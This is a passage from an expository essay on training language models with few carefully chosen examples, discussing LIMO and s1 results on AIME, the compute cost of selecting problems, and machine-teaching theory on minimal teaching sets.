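In early 2025 two projects seemed to show that language models could learn difficult mathematics from very few examples. For *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of problems. They removed those that a 7-billion-parameter model could solve in a few attempts, then those that much stronger models solved too often, and balanced the rest by subject, which left 817. They then collected solutions from people and from models such as DeepSeek-R1, and kept those that explained the crucial steps and included checks of the results.

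Fine-tuning on this set raised the score of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, from 16.5% to 57.1% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The same model scored 50.2% after training on 114,000 examples from a broader collection, so the data multiplier was at least 140. Training on 100,000 problems with less careful solutions lowered the model's score from 16.5% to 6.5%.

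The other project, s1, selected 1,000 examples from a pool of 59,000. The table combines LIMO's results with those that Dohmatob and colleagues collected. All the models started from the same family of 32-billion-parameter models, but the training sets came from different sources.

| Training examples | All AIME questions | Hard AIME questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 1.0% |
| 817 (LIMO) | 57.1% | – |
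| 1,000 | 56.7% (s1) | 28.4% |
| 10,000 | – | 52.1% |
| 59,000 (the pool for s1) | 53.3% | – |
| 114,000 | 50.2% | 47.9% |
| 1 million | – | 64.9% |

The s1 model, trained on 1,000 selected examples, did about as well as a model trained on the full pool of 59,000. That result matters more than s1's lead, which was one question out of 30 in the competition. The lead may have nothing to do with the choice of examples, because s1's thinking time before answering was also controlled.

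Ye and colleagues argue that the model had already learned mathematics during pretraining on general text, and that the 817 examples showed it how to use this knowledge in long, careful solutions. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents s1 as part of its own work, likewise describes the ability to reason as latent in the pretrained model.

The paper's best evidence is a test on Qwen1.5, an older model with the same design and size but weaker pretraining data. After training on the same 817 examples, it scored 10.0% on the AIME and 60.4% on MATH500, a broader mathematics test on which the newer model scored 94.8%. If the examples had contained the skill, the older model should have gained much more from them.

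The results on hard questions suggest that bringing out existing skills has limits. A thousand examples were far from enough for these questions, and the score was much higher with a million. Dohmatob and colleagues' theory is that the model is already strong on most questions, so a few hard examples refine what it can do, but it is weak on the hardest ones and needs broad practice. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026), a newer theoretical paper on training with the hardest examples, interprets the results on small datasets as a sign that quality, diversity and difficulty may matter more than quantity. That seems right for skills a model nearly has, but much less so for skills it lacks.

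The content of the examples mattered. With the same 500 problems, training on the best solutions led to AIME scores about 15 percentage points higher than training on the worst. With solutions from the same model, training on 500 competition problems gave a score 16 points higher than training on 500 simple ones. Better material produced these gains, though some of them come from distillation, because stronger models wrote many of the solutions.

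The 140-fold difference in the number of examples applies only to the last step of training. Given the limit on example length, 817 examples contain at most 13 million tokens and 114,000 contain at most 1.9 billion. The difference is less than 0.2% of a trillion tokens, and pretraining uses many trillions.

Finding the 817 problems also took a lot of computation. If the first filter used a 7-billion-parameter model to make one 1,000-token attempt at each of 10 million problems, it would use 1.4 × 10^20 FLOPs, at two FLOPs per parameter per token. That is more than 50 times the compute needed for one training pass over the chosen examples. A pass over the 114,000 examples takes at most 3.6 × 10^20 FLOPs, so with three attempts at each problem, the search would use more compute than the smaller set saves in a single pass.

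### What the teacher has to know

The largest reductions in training examples all rely on knowledge the learner doesn't have. In the line example, the teacher knows the cut-off, and the teacher who claims that y = 4 also knows the learner's penalty. A perfect pruning score requires knowing the true boundary, and LIMO relied on correct solutions and on models strong enough to identify which problems were hard.

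When people already understand the material, the difficulty is finding the best examples. Goldman and Kearns showed that choosing the smallest teaching set is equivalent to covering a collection of objects with as few sets as possible. That well-known problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Always picking the example that eliminates the most remaining wrong answers gives a teaching set within a logarithmic factor of the smallest size. But this rule needs a list of the wrong answers, and nobody can list every mistaken idea a language model might form. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, also found a natural class of logical formulas for which even the smallest teaching set is exponentially large.

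The work of selecting examples matters less when many learners share the result, as with the "foundation datasets" that Sorscher and colleagues imagine, if the examples suit more than one model. For known rules and methods, theory allows gains of well over 300 times compared with random examples. The gain over human education would be smaller, because human teachers already choose their examples, as when a geology teacher picks rocks that show the difference between two types.

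A teacher can't place an example on either side of an answer that nobody knows yet. A researcher can still choose good experiments, as the learner on the line does with its ten questions, and the parity curriculum also works without anyone knowing the secret positions in advance. This could take far less data than collecting examples at random. But the researcher then has to run an experiment to answer each question, and a drug trial or a large training run may take months. Real experiments are also noisy, so one result rarely halves the possibilities.

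Once someone has made a discovery, it can be taught like any other known material. An AI might need ten experiments to find a cut-off, but could then teach it with two examples.
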